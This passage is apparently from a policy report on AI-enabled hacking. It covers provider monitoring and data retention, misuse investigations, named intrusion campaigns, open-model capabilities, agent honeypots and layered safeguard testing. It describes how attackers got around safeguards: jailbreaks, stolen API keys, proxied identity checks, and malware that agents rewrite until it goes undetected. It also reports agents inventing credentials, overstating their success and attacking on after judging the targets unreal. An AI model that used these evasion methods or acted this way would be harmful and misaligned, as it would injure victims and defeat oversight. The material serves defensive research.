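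Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For some months, these customers were therefore not covered by the cross-session monitoring that Anthropic had called essential in August. They were probably among its less risky customers, but without it the thief in the bank example would have been harder to catch.

### How OpenAI's rules compare

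OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps the content. The main difference is that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives a signal with the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't see the conversations, even after a flag.

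This is the safer design if the customer may be dishonest, because the customer can't hide the alert from OpenAI. But it may be less fair to honest customers. OpenAI could restrict a penetration tester's account because of a label such as "credential theft" without knowing that the tester had a contract. The tester can appeal and share the relevant conversations, but sharing them gives up some of the privacy that the system was meant to protect.

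OpenAI's current API rules offer several arrangements, which cover business use in general, not just security work. The table compares Anthropic's two arrangements for Covered Models with the OpenAI arrangements that store conversations.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Whether the provider's staff can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule | Anthropic or the cloud company, for 30 days | Approved reviewers can, for example after an automated flag |
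| Anthropic's EFS | The customer | No |
| OpenAI's default | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | The rules don't exclude it |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | No |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | No, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for content that its classifiers flag | Yes |

OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review under all these arrangements.

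OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after telling them in writing. It can impose Safety Retention if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. This is more targeted than Anthropic's June rule, which covered every business that wanted the strongest models. But OpenAI first needs a reason to suspect a customer, and by then earlier conversations may already be gone.

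Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to have their data stored, but organisations already exempt from retention on the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero data retention for work on their own systems. Anthropic still requires retention for defensive products that members build for customers. It plans to let eligible members store the data themselves once EFS is generally available, and to open the programme to Amazon Bedrock customers who use EFS.

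The storage requirement is reasonable for these accounts because a single session often doesn't show whether a test is authorised. If their logs moved to EFS, Anthropic's reviewers would no longer cover the users whose alerts are hardest to judge. The customer's staff know which tests they have approved, but an outside reviewer would be more useful if one of those staff is misusing the account.

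## Investigating misuse, closing accounts and warning victims

Suppose a monitor alerts an investigator at the AI provider that an agent is trying a list of passwords on a retailer's login server. The right response depends on whether the user is a criminal, a tester hired by the retailer, or a thief using an honest customer's account.

### Following the alert

The investigator first checks whether an attack is still under way. If the latest tool result shows that a password worked, they should pause the session at once and study it afterwards. They also need to compare the agent's claims with the raw tool results, since GTG-1002's agents reported passwords that didn't work. They should check attackers' claims too. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes criminals who said they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes,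 and presents this only as their claim.

Before closing any account, the investigator should copy the conversations, tool results, login records and payment details to storage that nobody can edit without detection. The ordinary copies may disappear after 30 days, and the provider may need the evidence later if the customer appeals, a victim asks what the attacker took or the police open a case.

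Investigators then look for the attacker's other accounts by searching for shared details, such as an email address. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Most links of this kind could have an innocent explanation.

| Shared detail | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Anthropic found thousands of fake accounts that used virtual payment cards | One company pays for many employees, or a customer uses a virtual card for privacy |
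| Network | Two Chinese surveillance operations used the same commercial VPN exit | Strangers share VPN exits all the time |
| Registration | OpenAI's phishing case | Someone stole the email account |
| Behaviour | A fake-news network sent Claude prompts with the same fixed output format | Users copied the same public template |

Several links together are much stronger evidence of who controls an account, but they don't show what that person did with it. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

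Evidence from outside the AI company can help its investigators. In another case from October 2025, OpenAI linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in the groups' Telegram channel. In the Korean-language malware case, OpenAI found technical details that overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix.

To judge intent, the investigator can ask the user for a contract and contact the retailer independently. A professional record isn't enough to show good intent. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Another kept a scope file for each target, much as a penetration tester would.

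If the retailer confirms the test, the provider should restore access. If a thief is using a stolen API key, the account's owner is a victim too, so the provider should cancel the key, warn the owner and leave the account open. If the user is an attacker, the provider should close all the linked accounts.

Closing one of an attacker's accounts may warn them to move the rest, but waiting to find every account gives the attacker more time. A reasonable compromise is to block dangerous requests immediately and close the accounts together once the investigator has found most of them.

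### Warning the people affected

The provider may know about a break-in before the victim does, because the victim's name and data appear in the agent's tool results. A useful warning lists the times of the attack, the systems and credentials involved, and the IP addresses it came from, so that the victim can search its own logs. The investigator should find the victim's phone number independently and call, rather than write to an email address in the stolen files, because the attacker may be reading the victim's email.

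When the victim is a software supplier, its customers need warnings as well. In one operation described in Anthropic's report, criminals broke into a supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. A thief can use a token to log in without a password until someone cancels it, so a warning that arrives a week later may come too late.

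Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so outsiders can't be sure whom it told in a particular case. But it has become more open with other defenders. Kevin Beaumont had criticised its GTG-1002 report for including no indicators of compromise, but the September report lists attackers' network addresses in several cases.

The provider should also use the investigation to improve its detectors. A rule based on how the attacker works may last longer than one that looks for the attacker's network address, which stops working when the attacker changes address. The provider should test any new rule on harmless traffic before using it.

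### What 832 banned accounts had in common

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers included only those with enough detail to classify.

They started with a summary of each account's activity, picked out the techniques it described and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The most common uses of Claude came before a break-in or didn't require working inside a network live:

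- 69% of accounts developed attack tools, mostly malware
- 64.7% disguised files or code
- 55.9% sought to collect data from a computer
- 54.9% sought to disable or weaken defences
- 6.5% used Claude for lateral movement between compromised machines

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds three components: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Suppose a beginner with no bad intent accidentally gets an agent to write a working worm, and an investigator rates the three components 0, 0.9 and 0.8 out of 1. Multiplying them gives 0, while adding them gives 1.7 out of 3, which is high enough to attract attention. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack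 will succeed.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Stealing stored passwords and planting *web shells*, hidden scripts that let an attacker control a web server, were also much more common among the highest-risk accounts.

Attackers' technical skill explained only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28), and the number of techniques they used explained about 7%. Whether they used Claude through a chat window, a programming tool or the API made no clear difference. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts had used more. The researchers attribute its score to how it connected the techniques, with an agent deciding what to do next.

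These findings partly result from how the score is calculated. The researchers say that it gives the most weight to lateral movement, password theft and web shells, so accounts that did these things were bound to score higher. They checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking hardly changed. They don't report the same check for lateral movement.

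The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

For example, suppose 500 accounts write malware and another 500 break into networks, and the provider catches 80% of the malware writers but only 20% of the intruders. Its sample contains 400 malware writers and 100 intruders, so intruders seem to make up 20% of attackers when they are actually half. If the provider then improves its detectors and catches 60% of intruders, their share of the sample rises to 43%, although the attackers haven't changed.

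The study also treats each account as a separate actor, so an operation with ten accounts could count ten times. Because it includes only banned accounts, it can't show how often honest testers do the same things. That comparison matters because Anthropic is expanding its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques associated with high scores. Lateral movement is routine in authorised red-team exercises, so a detector that relied on it alone would flag many customers in Anthropic's two offensive access tiers.

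### Three operations from 2026

Anthropic's September report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company calls the cases its most notable, not typical ones. For the hacking cases, the report describes the harm the attackers had already done, but not what triggered detection or whether they came back, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner Anthropic might have stopped them.

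A Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The attackers copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Their AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rewrote any detected malware until it went undetected, so warning victims to look for one particular file would have had limited value.

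Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to press the company to pay. They also broke into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and worked with authorities, other companies and victims to repair the damage. The criminals had also stolen API keys from some victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

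In the third case, GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members. The activist ran the month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

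The activist also built a search engine that let users look up, by name, people linked to the targeted political movement, and published it on the dark web. Closing accounts couldn't take that site down. The activist had tampered with one victim's backups too, so if that victim had known only about the break-in, it might have restored the infection along with its files.

### How other companies' accounts compare

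Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) says that a human is typically still involved in attacks that use AI, and that AI helps research targets, write malware and sort stolen data. In Anthropic's report, by contrast, AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations directly.

The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic selected unusual cases, some of them later than Microsoft's post, and people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic's larger study also fits Microsoft's description fairly well, since most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare tools and few used it to move through a network. In its later Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) warned that AI lets attackers act with greater autonomy and that attackers also steal access to AI services.

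Google sometimes detected attackers earlier. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that one group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details before a phishing campaign against Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group used Gemini to collect information on people in Pakistan. Google disabled both groups' assets.

In May, Google described the first *zero-day exploit* that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use this one widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives a fuller account. It draws on Gemini and on the Mandiant unit's investigations of break-ins, so Google can learn about attacks that never involved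 its own model.

Even a fast investigation may be too slow for some attacks. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a credential-theft campaign that the attackers planned, built and ran in under six hours.

OpenAI's recent reporting offers less to compare, because its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers Russian and Iranian influence campaigns but no hacking. However, its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, supports Mittelsteadt and colleagues' point that attackers spread their work over several platforms and models.

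### What a ban achieves

Banning an account stops the attacker from using it, and the investigation behind the ban can help the provider find other accounts. A ban can't recover stolen data or disable software the attacker has already built. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform was already running on local models and kept working.

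The best evidence on whether banned users return comes from a case that did not involve hacking. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and worked with partners to take down the service's relay networks. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities and had changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models.

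According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that also came back after a ban and wrote video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

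Hackers can use the same resellers and false identities, and they may not lose much work when they switch accounts. The operation against roughly 50 organisations saved its target lists, instructions and stolen credentials between sessions, so its operators could presumably have resumed from a new account. The ShinyHunters affiliates could switch to a victim's API key, in which case closing their own accounts would hardly have slowed them.

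Providers can make it harder for banned users to return. In a scam case in Cambodia, OpenAI banned accounts and also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic can require a suspicious user to verify their identity, and tries to trace groups of fake accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately. But one criminal in Anthropic's report got around identity checks by running fake verification pages that passed victims' details to a real check, then taking over the session once the victim had passed.

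Safeguards can also push attackers towards less capable models. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. But less capable models can still do serious damage, since all the hacking operations in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

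## Detecting attacks that the provider cannot see

An attacker can download an open model and run it on their own machines instead of using a hosted one. There is then no account to ban and no provider to read the conversation. Defenders have to rely on whatever safeguards the developer built into the model before releasing it, and on what the target can see in its own network.

### Which safeguards survive a download

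| Safeguard | What remains when an operator runs an open model privately |
|---|---|
| Access checks | Nothing; anyone with the hardware can run the model |
| Limits on activities | Whatever the developer trained into the model, until someone trains it out |
| Limits on targets | The target's own defences |
| Confinement | Nothing, unless the operator wants it |
| Live monitoring | The target's view of its own network |
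| Cross-account monitoring | Victims and security companies comparing reports |
| Investigation | Victims' logs, and any machine the attacker leaves behind |

The refusals that developers train into open models have been weak so far. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 in 64–100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the government tests of Kimi K3 also found weak safeguards in an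 open model.

Running a large model privately isn't easy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and storing them at four bits each takes about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a desktop computer has. Many attackers would therefore have to rent hardware. The hosting company wouldn't normally read the session, but it has a payment record and can shut the machine down after a complaint. Other attackers will pay a company that serves the open model over the internet, and that company could monitor its customers as any other provider could. Only attackers who run a model on their own hardware, which is easier with a smaller model, avoid both kinds of company.

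### How far open models are behind

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several tests. On that index, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

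The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters about five months later, in November. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same as both have improved.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Differences this small could easily be luck, so the results support the claim that Kimi is about as good as Mythos 5, but not that it is better. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi never refused, and AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it.

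Neither model got into Zero Energy, the network that both of OpenAI's Astra models compromised in every completed run. The best restricted models are therefore still clearly ahead, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models during 2027. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks, and AISI cautions that success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

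### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release is attractive because it leaves nothing for a jailbreak to unlock. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more training in the later stages.

According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as the later training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

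Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the agent chose. It had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

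The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the gain presumably came from general skills such as reading unfamiliar code, debugging and persisting with a long task. A developer can't remove those skills without making the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for.

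The missing knowledge is also easy to replace. An attacker can give the agent a hacking manual or internet access, or train the downloaded model further on attack material. A developer that relies on removal alone should therefore expect the model to be somewhat less reliable for attacks, and attackers can restore what was removed. AISI's tests fit this expectation, since the released version kept up with Mythos 5 even after the removal. The tests don't show how the removal affected whole intrusions, because AISI had no unfiltered version to compare it with.

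Moonshot argued that an open release shouldn't push the frontier of hacking ability, and said Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It didn't promise that the model was harmless. It also wanted defenders to have the model, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Moonshot, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The removal of Kimi's hacking skills therefore looks even less important to an attacker, who could download the DeepSeek model instead.

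Publishing the comparison was still useful. Few developers show what their model can do with and without a safeguard. Without the 90.5% figure, outsiders might have thought the removal gave much stronger protection than it does.

### What the target can see

The attacker's conversation with the model may be private, but the attack still has to reach the victim. Sophos, a security company, stresses in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that attackers who use AI have to get in, move between machines and send data out through channels that defenders can watch.

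Some of this activity may look different when an agent does it. Commands may arrive a few seconds apart for hours without a break. One account may open sessions on dozens of machines at once, or run the same check on each machine in turn. After a failure, the agent may try many small variations of the same command. It may also try passwords that never existed, because agents sometimes make up credentials.

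None of these signs proves that the intruder is an AI. Simple scripts are also fast and repetitive, and so is the software that administrators use to update a thousand computers. Often the company doesn't need to know, because a sudden series of logins to 40 servers is a reason to lock the account, whoever or whatever is using it. An agent's likely speed mainly affects how the company responds, because if nobody reads an alarm until morning, the data may already be stolen.

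An attacker can hide an agent's speed by telling it to wait between commands. An intrusion of 300 commands takes 25 minutes at five seconds per command, but 50 hours at ten minutes per command. The slower pace gives defenders about two days to notice other signs of the attack, but an attacker with agents in a hundred networks may accept slow progress in each. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to stay below the thresholds of systems that detect unusual activity, to keep varying their code and tactics, and to blend in with companies' own agents.

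To make that last trick harder, they propose *agent IDs* for power companies and other critical infrastructure. An agent ID is a lasting credential that a legitimate agent attaches to its traffic and that software can check cryptographically. Criminals won't register their agents, and may steal someone else's ID. But if all of a company's agents carry IDs, automated activity without one becomes much more suspicious.

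When malware on the victim's computer calls a model over the internet, defenders can look for outgoing connections to AI services, which Sophos considers one of the few reliable ways to detect such malware. LameHug, which attackers used against Ukraine in 2025, used a hosted open model to write its commands as it ran, so antivirus software had little fixed code to recognise. Looking for these connections doesn't work if the attacker runs the agent outside the victim's network, as GTG-1002 did, because the victim's network then receives only the commands.

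### The case Sophos found

In May 2026 Sophos discovered about a dozen AI agents developing malware inside a customer's network. It found them because a rogue device kept producing new malicious programs. The operation was trying to evade security products, including those made by Sophos, which was monitoring the network.

The device's activity revealed an intruder, but Sophos discovered the agents because the attacker had carelessly left the whole development framework on a device that Sophos could examine. The recovered files showed that the agents had separate roles and had cut weeks of work to days. The files also contained the agents' claims of near-universal success against the security products, though Sophos thought the evidence didn't fully support those claims. Sophos later confirmed that the same operator went on to deploy ransomware and steal data.

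Without those files, Sophos might have found the malware and never known that agents wrote it. The company says that the records of many incidents don't show whether attackers used AI, and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove. Counts of such attacks are therefore a poor guide to whether open models are making things worse.

This attacker's agents ran through a commercial coding assistant, and one of them used Claude Opus 4.5, so the attacker was not relying only on a private open model. Network monitoring can evidently catch operations that also pass through a provider.

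### Decoys that attract agents

A *honeypot* is a decoy system that does no real work. Because honest users have no reason to touch it, it largely avoids the false alarms common in other monitors. A decoy server might get two visits in a month, and both would be worth investigating.

In their May 2026 paper, Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend *agent honeypots*, decoys designed specifically to attract autonomous attackers. The decoys are meant both to raise an alarm and to help defenders learn about the attackers. The researchers think that almost nobody knows how malicious agents behave in real networks, and that policymakers have no solid evidence of how common such agents are.

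The simplest decoy imitates a service, such as a login page, and records what visitors try. It is cheap and fairly safe, but a capable agent will soon find nothing behind the page. A real machine, or a small network full of invented files, can keep an agent busy for hours and show how it plans. This kind of decoy needs the same strict egress control as a test sandbox, because an intruder who takes it over could otherwise use it to attack others. A third design is a planted password that opens nothing and raises an alarm when someone tries it. Agents that collect every credential they find, as GTG-1002's did, would probably pick it up.

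A few decoys can cover a network reasonably well. Suppose a company has 95 real servers and five decoys, and an intruder explores 20 of the 100 at random. The chance that the intruder misses all five is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

so the company has about a 68% chance of an alarm. An agent that explores everything will certainly hit a decoy. One that already knows which server it wants may never touch any.

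Distinguishing an agent from other visitors is harder than detecting a visitor. Agents tend to differ from other visitors in ways that a designer could use to tell them apart, but a careful attacker can hide most of these differences.

| | Script | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between steps | Milliseconds, or a fixed delay | Seconds to minutes, with breaks | Often a few seconds, day and night |
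| Reaction to a strange error | Repeats the step or stops | Stops to think, then adapts | Adapts within seconds |
| Reaction to a note addressed to AI models | None | Probably suspicion | May do what the note asks |

The note uses prompt injection for defence. A file on the decoy might contain an instruction for any language model reading it to open a page with an unusual name. A script wouldn't follow the instruction, so a quick visit to that page suggests an agent. If there is no visit, an agent may still be present, because the model may have learned to ignore such instructions or the attacker's framework may filter them out.

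Combining signs matters most for decoys on the open internet, because scripts visit them constantly. If 20 of 100,000 visits come from agents, and a timing test wrongly labels one script in 1,000 as an agent, the test produces about 100 false matches, five times the number of real agents. Requiring the visitor to follow the note as well would remove nearly all of the false matches, but it would also miss every agent that ignored the note, so the remaining count is a minimum.

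Mittelsteadt and colleagues want organisations that already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents, which would be the quickest way to begin. They ask governments and philanthropists to fund public research on designs and detection methods, and to give companies incentives to develop products. This division makes sense because a public research network can measure how common agents are, while a company needs decoys inside its own network to learn about a break-in there.

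The most serious objection is that agents may learn to recognise decoys, especially if researchers publish the designs. Invented files tend to be too tidy, and a model can quickly check a thousand of them. Operators would have to keep changing their decoys and withhold some details, which would make it harder for other researchers to check their results. But suspicion doesn't always stop an agent. In the simulations that followed AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was attacking weren't real and carried on anyway.

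Not every agent that visits a decoy is malicious. It could belong to a student, a security researcher or a firm mapping the internet, so a visit to a public decoy shouldn't by itself lead to blocking or accusations. The company's own legitimate agents may also read the hidden notes, so the notes should contain only harmless instructions.

### Pooling what victims see

One company's logs may show only a stolen password and some odd commands. If 30 companies compare their logs, they may find that the same sequence of steps hit all of them in the same week. For open models, such comparison is the nearest substitute for a provider's cross-account monitoring.

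Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common alert format so that warnings about agents arrive faster and include the information recipients need. They also propose an *Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange*, an international body that would combine signals from AI companies, cloud platforms and others, and coordinate action against attackers, but AI companies can't contribute much about an agent they never served. The researchers also suggest studying a version of CRISP, a US programme that collects network data from electricity companies. This is more relevant to attacks that the provider cannot see because the evidence would come from the targets.

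A description of the intruder's behaviour, such as which systems it tried first and how it reacted to failure, stays useful longer than anything else victims can share. Writing one takes more work than listing file fingerprints and network addresses, and a company may worry that the description reveals its weaknesses.

### Buying time or moving attackers elsewhere

Supporters of strict provider safeguards mostly accept that open models will catch up, but they say the delay is valuable. In August, more than 100 people, including leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Fasano and colleagues make the same case for Project Glasswing, which started in April. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, so by their reckoning defenders had about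 four months before attackers could download a similar model.

The delay helps only if fixes reach users in time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The attack worked against six recent releases. A programme that finds thousands of flaws also produces thousands of published fixes, and each one can guide an attacker until users install it. America's CISA now gives government agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, a deadline it shortened partly because of AI.

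In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that the alarm about open models has been exaggerated. Lambert thinks that if Mythos had leaked in April, attacks would have become more frequent but not a new kind of disaster. An exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a Firefox exploit, for example, still has to bring people to a malicious website. Lambert held this view before a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October and still largely believes it, but is now "nervous about it". If Lambert is right, delaying open models by a few months prevents some harm, but not enough to justify every measure that could achieve the delay.

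Critics say that the safeguards just move attackers to other models, and some evidence supports this, including the British warning about cheap open models. But many attackers stay with hosted models, even when they have to steal API keys to do so, which suggests that the alternatives are still less convenient or less capable. The safeguards gain time by moving attackers to weaker models, and critics and supporters disagree mainly about how much that helps.

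When attackers move to an open model, the provider can no longer see them, which the time-buying view tends to leave out. Anthropic could map the GTG-1002 campaign and notify its victims because the attackers were using Claude. If they had used an open model, each victim would have had to find the intrusion alone. So it makes sense to block work that only the best closed models can do, because an attacker who leaves has to use a model that is several months behind. For an ordinary intrusion that an open model like Kimi K3.1 Pro can do just as well, refusing a suspicious user achieves less, and watching the account long enough to identify the targets may protect more people. Watching is risky, because the provider has to intervene before the agent does serious damage.

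The targets have to use the time, and some of them are slow. A hospital that needs a year to replace an old server can't do it in five months, but it can disconnect the server from the internet in an afternoon and put a decoy next to it.

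## Testing whether the safeguards hold

A few months' delay helps defenders only if the safeguards on the best closed models hold in the meantime, and testing each safeguard separately can't show whether they will. A monitor may have excellent recall but raise its alerts after attackers have stolen the data. Strict limits on ordinary accounts achieve little if criminals can easily get verified ones. The whole system therefore needs to be tested against the attackers it is meant to stop.

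### Planning the test

The evaluator should start by stating the harm specifically enough to make failure clear. "An unverified user gets enough help to break into a company with ordinary defences and copy its customer records" is specific enough, while "misuse" is too vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises companies to look for the steps at which an attacker would get stuck without the model. If one of those steps is writing the exploit, a system that writes it has failed, even if it refused a thousand requests to scan ports.

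The next factor is the attacker's resources, such as time, money, skill, the number of accounts and access to other models. The Forum notes that companies' risk thresholds mostly concern attackers with little expertise and generally don't address skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. A test that simulates a beginner would give little evidence of whether safeguards would hold against GTG-1002.

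The number of attempts an attacker makes matters as much as the attacker's skill. If a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, and the attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of resisting ten in a row and about a 1% chance of resisting 50. Real attempts resemble one another, so the model may do better. In its multi-turn tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attack within a given budget, which is much more informative than an average.

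Those tests attack the model without its production classifiers, which helps engineers find weaknesses in the model itself. But an attacker faces every layer at once, so the evaluator also has to test the layers together, including the weaker model that answers after a block. For Fable, that is usually Claude Opus 4.8. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, but a blocked attacker may still get useful help.

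The evaluator should also measure how much harm the attacker completes before anyone stops them. Suppose two systems each face 100 simulated data thefts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the theft | 30 | 65 |
| Caught after the theft | 60 | 5 |
| Never caught | 10 | 30 |
| Thefts completed | 70 | 35 |

System A catches 90 attacks and System B catches 70, but twice as many thefts succeed against System A. System A does let its provider warn more victims, 60 of 70 compared with five of 35 for System B.

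Any change to the model, the classifiers or the tools can bring back a weakness that had been fixed, so the provider has to repeat the tests. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on its new models. Old jailbreaks can't reveal new weaknesses, so half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker model that it didn't use to generate training data. Comparisons between models still need care, because OpenAI designed those prompts to beat its earlier models and therefore expected GPT-5.6 Sol to score poorly compared with Astra.

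Anthropic changed its automated attack test before releasing Fable 5.1, removing two tasks and adding seven. It also ran the new version on the older models, which kept the comparison fair. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 on the new test.

### Layers with the same blind spot

An evaluator can't calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its layers alone, because the result also depends on how much the layers' misses overlap. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If all three miss the same attacks, together they miss 20%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

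Even a partial overlap in what the layers miss can make the estimate far too low. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 attacks, and 100 of them use a disguise that fools all three layers. Each layer also misses 100 of the other 900, independently of the other layers. Each layer then misses 20% of all attacks, so multiplying the three miss rates predicts that 0.8% will get past all three. The actual figure is about 10.1%, roughly 13 times the estimate, because the 100 disguised attacks all get through, along with about 1.2 of the other 900 (900 × (1/9)³).

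Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would stop about one more attack, whereas updating any one existing layer to detect the disguise would stop most of the 100. The 10.1% figure is too optimistic for an attacker who discovers the disguise, because they will use it every time.

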